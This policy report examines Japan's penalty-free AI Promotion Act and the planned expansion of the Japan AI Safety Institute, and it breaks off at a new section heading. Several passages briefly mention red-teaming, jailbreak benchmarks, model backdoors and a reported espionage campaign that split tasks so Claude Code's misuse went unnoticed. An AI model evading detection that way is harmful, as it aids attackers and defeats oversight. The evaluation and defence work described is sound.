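# Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 and the expansion of the Japan AI Safety Institute

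## What the AI Promotion Act set up, and where the AI Safety Institute fits

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. Parliament passed it in May 2025 as Act No. 53 of that year. Its full title describes it as a law to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Act commits the state to promoting AI, creates a headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister, and requires a national plan, but it contains no penalties. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which predates the Act, evaluates AI systems and writes guidance on using them safely. It is not a regulator.

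Japanese officials call the law "the AI Act", but it has little in common with the European Union's AI Act. *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (Yakura, Albagli and colleagues at the law firm White & Case, 2026) contrasts the EU's wide-ranging duties and heavy fines with the Japanese law, which provides only for a basic plan and basic policy measures. The paper also sees no great break with earlier policy, since the government already relied before 2025 on soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, such as its AI Guidelines for Business.

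### From bill to statute

At an advisory council meeting in June 2025, Minoru Kiuchi, then minister for science and technology policy, traced the bill to an interim report that the government's outside advisers on AI had finished that February. His remarks are in the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The cabinet sent the bill to the House of Representatives, the lower house, on 28 February, according to the *Japan* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

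Two left-wing parties, the Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, voted against the bill in the lower house's Cabinet Committee, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The governing Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito voted for it, as did the Constitutional Democratic Party and the Japan Innovation Party. In that report, the Communist Party objects to military use of AI, not to the bill's lack of penalties. The bill describes AI as important for national security, and the Communist member Tetsuya Shiokawa wanted the government to rule out military use altogether. Kiuchi answered that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons.

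The weekly dates the committee vote to 18 April, but the committee's supplementary resolution, the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), is dated 24 April. Members use a supplementary resolution to tell the government how they want it to apply a law; it has no legal force. In this one, they ask for research on alignment (making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes) and for strict action against deepfake pornography, especially when it uses images of children. They also ask the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI, and not only to minimise risk.

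The House of Councillors, the upper house, passed the bill on 28 May. The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) lists five parties in favour: the four that had backed it in committee and the Democratic Party for the People. The largest opposition party was among those voting for the law, which carries no penalties. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the national plan and the headquarters needed more preparation, so the Act did not come fully into force until 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025).

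### What the Act asks, and of whom

The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to improve citizens' lives and help the economy develop soundly. Article 2 defines the technology broadly, as whatever is needed to artificially substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement, along with the information systems that use such technology.

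Article 3 sets out the Act's principles. Japan is to keep its own ability to research and develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive, partly for national security. Policy is to cover every stage from basic research to everyday use, and Japan is to try to lead in international cooperation. Paragraph 4, the one on risk, calls for transparency and "other necessary measures" because AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways may facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

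In January 2025, the bill's drafters prepared article-by-article notes for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the office that vets government bills. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025) gives examples of the harms they had in mind, such as a developer training a model on virus-writing data so that amateurs can produce malware, or an employee typing customers' personal details into an AI tool without knowing who else will see them. The notes treat such harms partly as an obstacle to adoption, because people who fear AI do not use it. Japan was already behind other advanced countries in AI use.

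The Act requires the state to draw up and carry out AI policy (Article 4) and local governments to do the same for their areas (Article 5). Universities, other research bodies and citizens need only "endeavor" to cooperate with that policy (Articles 6 and 8), but businesses "must cooperate" (Article 7). This is the only firm duty the Act places on private parties. It applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in their business, so it covers both a company training a large model and a shop with a chatbot. The Cabinet Office's notes justify the stronger wording by businesses' role in putting research to use in society.

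The Act does not specify what cooperation involves. Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) reported that the government can require businesses to cooperate in investigations into misuse of AI. But if a company refuses, no article lets officials fine it, order it to comply or take a product off the market. The government left out penalties to avoid discouraging technological development, according to Jiji Press' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025), and relies on existing laws such as the Penal Code and the copyright law to punish wrongdoing.

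Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines that reflect the intent of international norms. The drafters mainly had in mind the guiding principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched under Japan's chairmanship in 2023. The guidelines are not binding. The Cabinet Office reasoned in its notes that the international norms do not call for countries to compel their citizens, so Japan could properly respond with non-binding guidance.

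Article 16 is the nearest the Act comes to supervision. It gives the state a sequence of tasks:

- collect information on how people in Japan and abroad develop and use AI;
- analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and consider what to do about them;
- on the strength of the results, give guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others, or "take other necessary measures".

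The translated Act has no clause about naming companies, although press reports described such a power. The Japan News wrote that the government may investigate AI businesses and disclose the names of companies that use generative AI unscrupulously, and Jiji Press also described a provision for naming malicious businesses. Any power to publish names has to rest on the general words about providing information and taking other measures, which the government's own summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, describes as "guidance, advice and announcement". Article 16 also doesn't let officials enter premises or seize documents. An investigation depends on the duty to cooperate in Article 7, and so in practice on the company's willingness or its concern for its reputation.

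The last substantive provision, Supplementary Article 2, requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to take any action it finds necessary as a result. It sets no deadline. In January 2025 the drafters had described a more specific test, under which the government would consider what was needed, including new legislation, if previously unseen AI risks emerged or seemed likely to. The enacted clause does not mention risk, so the government can reopen the law for other reasons or leave it alone.

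### The headquarters and the people under it

Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs. The chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member, so it has the same members as the cabinet. It drafts the national plan, promotes its implementation and coordinates AI policy across ministries. Under Article 25 it may request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies, and where "particularly necessary" it may ask anyone else for help. The article sets no penalty for refusing. The headquarters hardly needs one for ministries, because the prime minister and the ministers concerned all sit on it.

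A body of that kind cannot do detailed work. Its first meeting, on 12 September 2025, lasted twenty minutes, according to the meeting record (AI Strategic Headquarters, 2025). The ministers used it to approve the organizational structure below them.

As part of this structure, the AI minister chairs a promotion council of senior officials. The AI Strategic Headquarters' decision establishing the council, *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), tasks it with getting ministries to carry out AI work jointly. Its members come from the National Security Secretariat, the police, the competition authority, the privacy regulator, the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator.

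The other part is an expert panel, which studies matters that need specialist knowledge, namely the guidelines of Article 13, the investigations of Article 16 and the national plan. Under the draft terms in the AI Strategic Headquarters' *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025), the prime minister appoints the members, the members elect their chair, and the panel may set up working groups. Sixteen members took part in the first meeting on 19 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要* (2025). Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, took the chair. The others at the meeting included academics, lawyers, people from companies such as Sony, NEC and the start-up Sakana AI, and the director of J-AISI, Akiko Murakami.

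The AI minister links all these levels by serving as deputy head of the headquarters and chairing the officials' council. A secretariat in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister on matters involving several ministries, handles the paperwork for the headquarters and the panel.

### How a Basic Plan comes about

Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan covering the basic policy, the measures the government should take, and anything else needed to advance them. The headquarters drafts the plan. The prime minister then seeks a cabinet decision and must publish the plan without delay. The same steps apply to any change.

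The first plan took a little over three months from outline to adoption. The Cabinet Office's outline, *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*, went to the headquarters in September 2025. Its chapters already followed the order of Article 18, and the chapter on measures had four headings: using AI, developing it, leading in its governance, and adapting society to it. At that month's headquarters meeting, the internal affairs minister raised the military use of AI abroad and the possibility of people losing control of the technology, and asked for specialists to study these issues thoroughly. The expert panel considered the plan and the guidelines during the autumn. On 19 December, the ministers approved both without changes in a ten-minute meeting (AI Strategic Headquarters, 2025). The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, and a second plan followed in July 2026.

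Article 18 does not mention public comment. If the government invites comments on a draft of the plan, it does so as administrative practice, and the Act does not require it to wait for them or answer them. Parliament does not vote on the plan either.

Once adopted, a plan directs ministries, and the headquarters checks whether they carry it out. The plan creates no separate obligations for companies, but Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with measures that include those in the plan.

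### The AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024, fifteen months before parliament passed the Act. It was the third such institute in the world, after the British and American ones, according to *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果*, slides that its secretariat presented in January 2026. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process. The government's annual innovation strategy for 2024 then designated it the central institution for AI safety in Japan.

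The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes itself as a government-related organisation in which twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part. Its secretariat is part of one of those five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The other four are research institutes, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics. In January 2026, the secretariat had about thirty staff, some of whom also worked for other parts of IPA.

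Two committees steer the institute. A council led by the Cabinet Office deals with government policy on AI safety, and the institute reports its plans and results to that council. A steering committee under the director handles the projects, and companies bring cases from fields such as healthcare and robotics to its working groups. Murakami, the director, worked at IBM's Japanese research laboratory before joining the insurer Sompo, where she is still group chief data officer.

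The institute has three formal roles. It supports the government by studying AI safety, developing evaluation methods and helping to set standards. It serves as a hub for Japanese companies and researchers, and it works with its counterparts abroad. So far it has mostly produced documents and tools: a guide to what an evaluation should cover, another on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), a handbook on data quality, and open-source software for running evaluations.

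J-AISI has no power over companies, so it cannot fine a developer, approve a model before release or block one afterwards. The division of work it proposed in the January 2026 slides would not give it such powers. Ministries would decide policy for their industries, and J-AISI would support them on technical points, including any certification scheme. It would take a leading part in building benchmarks and in assessing AI whose misuse or malfunction could do great damage, but it would only advise on keeping dangerous systems from being developed or distributed.

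The Act does not name J-AISI. Articles 13 and 16 assign the guidelines and the investigations to "the national government", which may ask the institute for technical help but does not have to. The closest link in the legal material is Article 25, which lets the headquarters request cooperation from public agencies. The Cabinet Office's notes list IPA as one of the agencies the drafters had in mind. Otherwise, the institute's tasks come from government strategies, the ministries on its council, and now the two Basic Plans, which both call for a larger institute.

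Personal ties also matter. The Cabinet Office's February 2025 minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), show that Murakami was deputy chair of the study group on AI rules that met before the bill. She now sits on the expert panel that advises on the plans.

This arrangement lets the government give J-AISI more staff and new tasks without going back to parliament. A later cabinet could shrink the institute just as easily. But the government would need a change in the law before it could make a company hand over a model for testing.

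## The case for promotion without penalties

The AI Promotion Act's drafters deliberately left out powers to compel compliance. They reasoned that Japan uses AI less and invests far less in it than other advanced countries, and that existing laws already cover most of the harm AI can do. Technology also changes faster than parliament can legislate, while officials can revise guidance within months.

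The governing Liberal Democratic Party took this position before there was a bill. Its *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) set the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. It proposed relying mainly on voluntary action by companies, with soft law and only as much hard law (legally enforceable duties) as necessary. In August 2024 Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, set out four principles for AI rules, which Fumiko Kudo's *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* (2024) quotes. The rules would start from guidelines and add further measures in proportion to the risk, be flexible enough to keep up with technology and business, fit international norms, and cover the government's own purchases of AI.

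None of this ruled out binding law. *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), published in May by the government's AI Strategy Team, has sections on when to use hard law and on developers of high-risk AI with a large impact. The advisers' interim report of February 2025, which led to the Act, recommended combining laws with guidelines, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. The advisers also wanted the government to keep studying rules for future risks once the first measures were in place. So the position is mostly that Japan should promote AI now and legislate against a particular danger later if existing law turns out not to cover it.

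### Existing laws and quick guidance

Despite the government's preference for soft law, J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists many statutes that apply to AI, including those on privacy, copyright, unfair competition, road traffic and aviation. Some of these laws carry penalties, and the government is willing to add more. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) describes a 2026 amendment to the privacy law that drops the need for consent when companies share personal data solely for AI development or similar statistical work, and penalises companies that break the conditions. The government therefore accepts penalties in laws that apply to AI, but objects to including them in a general AI law.

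Existing law leaves some legal questions open, so under the second plan officials are to write guidance on how tort law applies when someone uses another person's voice without permission, and to consider whether the Unfair Competition Prevention Act needs changing.

The argument about speed goes back to what Japanese officials call "agile governance". The idea, as the think tank Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, is that detailed rules fixed in advance soon go out of date in a field like AI and may hold back innovation. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in 2024, are a fair example of the alternative. The Digital Agency's *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向* (2026) shows that by February 2026 officials had drafted an update that defined AI agents (systems that act to achieve a particular goal). Officials did not need a vote in parliament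 to do this.

Quick revision has drawbacks, though, because companies can't easily prepare for guidance, or argue with it, if they see it late. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in June 2026 that it had less than a week to comment on the draft of the second plan. It asked for about a month, and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines issued under the Act. An expert group has been reviewing the risk section of the business guidelines since August 2026. Its secretariat withheld its briefing papers from the public at each of the first three meetings, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026), an article on the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

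Japan's Act has no banned uses or risk classes. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses of AI, puts detailed duties on high-risk systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to FPF.

### How far behind Japan is

According to government figures, 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States. Private AI investment in 2024 was $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. That is more than a hundred times as much, in an economy about seven times the size of Japan's.

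According to the second plan, Japan had fallen further behind "other growing countries" in both AI use and private investment by 2025, although large companies and research institutions were adopting AI rapidly.

Survey figures for companies are less stark. The economy ministry's *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026) reproduces a 2025 survey by IPA, J-AISI's host agency. In it, 22.6% of Japanese companies had adopted generative AI, compared with 26.5% of American and 18.4% of German ones. The difference was larger among companies still trying it out, at 16.7% in Japan, 32.0% in the United States and 28.5% in Germany.

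Officials see slow adoption of AI as harmful because they hope AI will make up for a shrinking workforce. According to Cabinet Office slides from July 2026, the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about a fifth, or some 15 million people, over thirty years. Real wages per person rose about 3% over the same period, while American wages rose about 50%. The slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

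I have found the lag itself well supported, but

 the link between the lag and penalties is much weaker. In a September 2025 talk, Shoji Watanabe's *AIの現状と課題* (2025), the reasons given for low use are that people don't see the benefits of AI, that they worry about malfunctions, and that Japanese organisations have few IT staff of their own because they contract out their software. Fear of penalties is not among them. Worry about malfunctions could even be an argument for stricter rules, if such rules made people trust AI more.

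In February and March 2026 the government asked the public which rules were hindering AI, and received 610 submissions. The Cabinet Office's summary lists related reforms on self-driving vehicles, the reading of medical images, the law on lawyers' work and the presence of estate agents when buyers hear the terms of a sale. The rules involved are old and apply to particular trades, and the government could relax them whether or not the AI Promotion Act had penalties. FPF also notes that investors care about data, computing power and talent as well as regulation. The widening gap isn't evidence against the Act either, since the Act came fully into force only in September 2025.

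### The guidelines and the two plans

The guidelines of 19 December 2025 cover both the development and the use of AI. They build on the Hiroshima norms, which include a code of conduct and a broader set of twelve principles. According to J-AISI, the code is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, and the principles apply to everyone who designs, provides or uses such systems, including businesses that only use them. The twelfth principle encourages people to improve their digital literacy and share information about risks. The Japanese guidelines likewise state that members of the public should learn enough about AI to use it appropriately.

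Companies can report publicly on how they follow the Hiroshima code. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, nine of them Japanese. This is a small number for a framework meant to replace legal duties, though the code is aimed only at developers of advanced AI.

The first Basic Plan follows the four headings of its outline: use, development, governance and social change. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune summarizes the development goal as "trustworthy AI" at every level from infrastructure to applications, and says the social change heading covers changes to industry, employment and institutions. The plan contains little regulation in the usual sense.

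The second plan keeps these four pillars but centres on agentic AI, which makes plans, carries them out, checks the results and revises the plans. It favours AI built for particular industries and AI that controls machines, where Japan has useful data from factories and other workplaces. It also adds the principle of "trying first", and the government intends to set the example through GENAI, an in-house AI service for 180,000 of its employees.

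The second plan expresses more concern about risk than one would expect from a promotional document. It lists chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility and cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself. In response, it proposes "responsible agile governance", which combines changes to rules with technical controls built into AI systems and better management inside organisations. It also promises more advice for people harmed by AI and continued study of who should be liable.

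The government has committed to carrying out its Article 16 inquiries "in a more agile manner" and to reviewing its rules continuously, "including the AI Act". It made this promise less than a year after the Act came fully into force. Defenders of light-touch regulation can fairly say that this is how the approach is meant to work, but it also means that the government no longer assumed the Act was sufficient.

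### Distrust and the doubts about authority

Many people in Japan were uneasy about AI from the start, and the Cabinet Office lists this anxiety, alongside slow adoption, as a reason for the law on its page about the Act. The draft interim report drew 4,557 comments, of which the Cabinet Office attributed 4,217 to individuals.

The outline of the December 2025 guidelines drew another 352 comments in one week. Some people wanted rules with penalties and compulsory labels on AI-generated content, because false information was already causing harm. Others objected that the government was relying on citizens' judgement before acting itself. In the summary of results, the Cabinet Office replied that it would take the comments into account in the guidelines and in future policy, which commits it to very little.

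Members of parliament had doubts too, though most voted for the bill. Committees in both houses attached resolutions to it. The lower house committee asked for strict action against deepfake pornography, and sexual deepfakes became one of the first subjects of an Article 16 inquiry.

The usual defence of the Act's weak authority is that Japanese companies care about their reputations. FPF concedes that the Act may look weak next to the EU's fines, but argues that being publicly identified as an irresponsible business could be a powerful deterrent in Japan. The evidence so far gives this argument limited support.

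### Article 16 in practice

The government began its first two inquiries before the headquarters existed and reported on them in September 2025. One examined apps that can produce sexual deepfakes, the harm to victims and how the images spread. Officials found that the images had become easy to make, and feared they would spread further because a non-profit organisation was recording more victims. The other inquiry examined AI in recruitment and staff appraisal. Officials found that only some companies used such systems, but expected the number to grow.

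Both inquiries led to further study. The Cabinet Office said it would keep investigating deepfakes with other ministries and consider the necessary measures. On recruitment, it said it would consider measures if they proved necessary. It also planned later inquiries into how companies use AI and what developers do to improve safety. Such surveys are useful for policy, but they don't show whether a company will change its conduct when the government asks.

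Requests to individual companies are a better test. In 2025 the government asked OpenAI to improve Sora, its video generator, after users made videos closely resembling Japanese anime, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). A more serious case followed in January 2026, when users of X were using Grok, the platform's built-in AI tool, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements and report its plans. It also sent written questions about X's safeguards against deepfakes and other images that violate privacy or intellectual property, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

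Kimi Onoda, then the AI minister, made the request public on 16 January. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that X had not responded by then. Onoda threatened to examine "all possible options, including legal measures". The government had not yet issued formal guidance under the Act, but kept it as an option in case X did not improve.

Grok's developer, xAI, announced on 14 January that it had restricted the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). But it is hard to credit Japan with much of this, because several governments were pressing X at the time, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation two days earlier under a law with binding duties. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change and kept its investigation open.

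Japan has stronger tools in other laws. Under a separate act, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) required reports from some online platforms and found that Google and X had not published all the information the act requires. In July 2026 the ministry formally recommended that both companies correct and republish their material by 31 August. This supports the claim that existing laws can provide some of the enforcement that the AI Promotion Act lacks, though a duty to publish information does not govern what an image generator may produce.

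By autumn 2026 the government's advisers had doubts about Article 16. A working group under the expert panel met on 28 October to consider changes to the Act. Its minutes do not identify speakers, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports their main points. One was that voluntary information-gathering works in some areas but not in others, and that some disclosure may now need binding law. Another was that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been harmed, so it is unclear whether officials could use it to demand a report when harm is only likely. A third was that laws for particular industries mostly govern the use of AI and do not cover the development and testing of models.

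The group's outline of 18 November added a plainer fact. Some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The outline gives neither the companies' names nor the subjects of the inquiries, so nobody outside the government can tell how serious the refusals were. It also means that the document put no reputational pressure on those companies. I think this is the strongest evidence against relying on cooperation alone, because

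 the state cannot judge a risk if the companies that know most about it decline to answer.

The case for light regulation still stands, but in a narrower form. Members of the working group warned against using AI law to address every AI risk, and said companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them. They also worried that rules the government couldn't enforce abroad would burden mainly Japanese businesses. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties to the Act, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). But under the working group's outline, existing laws and guidelines would still deal with most risks, and new duties would apply only to providers of high-capability AI, meaning AI able to play a central part in causing grave harm. The group saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI, and thought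 it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such.

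## The case for a larger AI Safety Institute

With or without penalties in the AI Promotion Act, officials need people who can test AI models to judge whether a model is dangerous. Japan has few of them. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper of 7 April on strengthening J-AISI, says the institute had overwhelmingly less money and fewer staff than its British and American counterparts. It lists 31 people, including some who also worked for IPA or RIKEN, and ¥380 million from a supplementary budget, which added money partway through fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025). Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 200 staff, 90 of them specialists, and an initial budget of £100 million, or about ¥20 billion.

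The American comparison supports the argument less well. By the same count, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about 30 people in 2024, though it aimed for 80. Its budget of $10 million was about four times the sum given for J-AISI. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, with a staff no larger than Japan's, so headcount can't fully explain what J-AISI lacks. The American centre is also not an obvious model now. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

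### What J-AISI can do now

In January 2026 the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* reported that J-AISI lacked the researchers and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. Its foreign counterparts had dedicated test systems and computing power, and examined frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. J-AISI had not checked models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. Officials concluded that it was producing only safety guides for companies because it lacked people and money.

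J-AISI took part in joint tests with institutes abroad, with results published in July 2025, according to its *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*. In the same fiscal year, it expanded its red-teaming guide with detailed procedures after trying the method on a prototype AI system. Its other main guide sets out ten aspects of safety that an evaluation should cover.

The institute released the first version of its open-source test tool in September 2025. *AISIの活動紹介* (Murakami, 2026), by the institute's director, explains that the tool reuses existing software, such as Inspect, for automatic tests. J-AISI adds checks from its own guide, such as whether a developer tracks where its data came from. All this is fair evidence that the staff can design an evaluation and explain it to companies, but much weaker evidence that they could find a dangerous ability in a new frontier model.

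Other organisations did some of J-AISI's work. The Cabinet Office's January paper gives the example of a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which the National Institute of Informatics built and J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors developed a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, which J-AISI also published under its own name. An institute that depends on other people's work may struggle when it needs an answer quickly. Officials also admitted that J-AISI had not managed to direct the national research institutes, which have much of Japan's expertise.

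### From 30 staff to 200

The first target was to "immediately" double J-AISI's staff of roughly 30. It appeared in a draft of the first AI Basic Plan, according to Asia News Network's 12 December article, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The plan the cabinet adopted later that month called for fundamentally strengthening the institute, including its ability to evaluate whether AI models are appropriate, according to the economy ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

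Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went much further at the AI Strategic Headquarters meeting of 19 December. According to the Cabinet Office, she told the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, and the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to gather people from industry, academia and every ministry, aiming for an organisation of 200, on a par with Britain's. On the same day, the Liberal Democratic Party published an emergency proposal that also took the British institute as its benchmark but asked for 60 people as a first step.

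The Cabinet Office's April roadmap provides for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. That is closer to the party's figure than to Prime Minister Takaichi's target of 200, which the roadmap sets no date for reaching. The second Basic Plan, of July 2026, promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and recruit more people with technical expertise, but sets no staffing target.

| Date | Source | Target | Progress |
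|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Asia News Network, on the draft first plan | Double about 30 staff "immediately" | 30 staff in March 2026, according to Murakami |
| 19 December 2025 | Prime minister's instruction, in the Cabinet Office's April paper | 200 staff, with no deadline | The April roadmap stops at 100 |
| 7 April 2026 | Cabinet Office roadmap | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028 | The first deadline is March 2027 |
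| July 2026 | Cabinet Office, second plan | "Fundamentally strengthen", more technical staff | No number to measure against |

Three months after the call to double the staff immediately, the headcount had not changed. In May, Murakami still described the growth to about 60 as a plan.

J-AISI's funding grew faster than its staff. The regular budget for fiscal 2025 included ¥600 million for AI safety and security as a whole, with J-AISI as the central body, according to the Cabinet Office. That year's supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office requested about ¥680 million for a new item under which J-AISI and related bodies would help make AI agents secure.

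J-AISI is still a small part of Japan's AI spending. The total for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion, up from ¥196.9 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. More than three quarters of it, ¥387.3 billion, goes to an economy ministry project to develop foundation models for robots and other physical AI. Parliament has not yet passed a budget for fiscal 2027, so J-AISI doesn't know whether it will get anything like ¥8.8 billion again, which makes it hard to offer people long-term jobs.

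### What the new staff would do

The April paper sorts foreign approaches into three groups. Britain and the United States build up testing ability inside government, the EU relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea lean on open-source software and their research communities. Officials want Japan to borrow from all three. Companies and researchers would help make benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks), and the government would be able to run evaluations itself and give technical help with drafting any rules that are needed.

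The most ambitious new function is to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security. In these tests, evaluators ask a model for help with something dangerous, try to get around its refusals, and judge whether its answers would meaningfully help an attacker. The subjects listed in the roadmap include chemical and biological weapons production, deepfakes, and copyright infringement. J-AISI would start with new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it, and move from language models to agents and robots. The Cabinet Office's second plan presents such testing as a way to deter events that threaten national security.

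J-AISI is also to measure how good models are at hacking. In support of this, officials' papers summarise an Anthropic report on a September 2025 espionage campaign, in which a group backed by the Chinese government used the company's Claude Code tool to carry out most of an attack. In this new kind of attack, people did only 10 to 20% of the work. The attackers split the operation into small technical tasks, which made the misuse hard to spot. In her May slides, Murakami also cites Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from public release because of its hacking ability. She notes that the British institute was already testing various models, while J-AISI was still preparing to.

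Testing before release won't catch everything, so the institute would also collect reports of vulnerabilities and incidents, including incidents abroad and information that falls outside existing reporting channels. J-AISI would assess the reports and share them with the National Cybersecurity Office, the National Security Secretariat, and the defence and economy ministries. For serious international incidents, the April paper proposes a joint response by government, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that use AI. J-AISI already has a guide to responding to AI incidents, but running a response involves different work.

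Both kinds of testing need secure computers, data and software so that staff can run a model repeatedly and compare the results. Under the roadmap, J-AISI would build this environment in fiscal 2026 and carry out evaluations afterwards. It would work with partners, especially the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT).

On 14 October, NICT announced a project with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet to deploy a platform that continuously and automatically tests generative AI with borderline questions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The partners hope to have it running in fiscal 2027. This should help J-AISI, but it also means that some of Japan's testing capacity is growing outside the institute that is supposed to lead it.

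Finally, somebody has to act on the results. Under the April paper, the institute would give technical support to Article 16 inquiries. The second plan calls for mechanisms to connect J-AISI's evaluations to ministries' rules, guidelines and daily operations. It would also gather evaluation findings at the AI Strategic Headquarters and encourage ministries to review their own rules "voluntarily". The right people would therefore learn of an alarming test result, but they would not be obliged to act on it.

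### The economy ministry's programme

The economy ministry's January 2026 plan, which runs to March 2027, shows what some of the new money will fund. One of the plan's two tasks is for J-AISI to study how companies in Japan and abroad build and use AI agents, write a guide, and develop a tool for assessing the agents' particular risks. The fields the ministry has in mind include healthcare and robotics.

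The second task is to build benchmarks. Contractors are to prepare pairs of similar datasets, one for training models and one for testing them, and write software that checks whether the tests are valid. The planned categories include bias, information leaks, robotics and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The ministry also wants a scheme for certifying AI systems as safe.

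Its targets are modest and easy to count: one guide and one tool for agents, then three published datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme. J-AISI could meet all of them without testing any frontier models. The ministry says it aims to increase private investment in AI by helping companies use and develop it with confidence. It also worries that Japan lacks an adequate system for responding when an advanced AI fails and nobody can work out why.

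The money passes from the Cabinet Office to the economy ministry, then as a grant to IPA, which pays private companies to do much of the work. The ministry's plan does not include the programme's cost. The arrangement gets projects started before J-AISI has hired anyone, but it still relies on contractors, a practice the Cabinet Office had just criticised.

The benchmarks could still be useful groundwork. Murakami calls them the foundation of the test environment that J-AISI wants to build, and foreign institutes have less reason to develop tests in Japanese. The Cabinet Office's list of uses for the ¥8.8 billion also includes a study of how to assess frontier models, agents and physical AI in advance, with a view to a dedicated test system.

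### Borrowed staff, pay and independence

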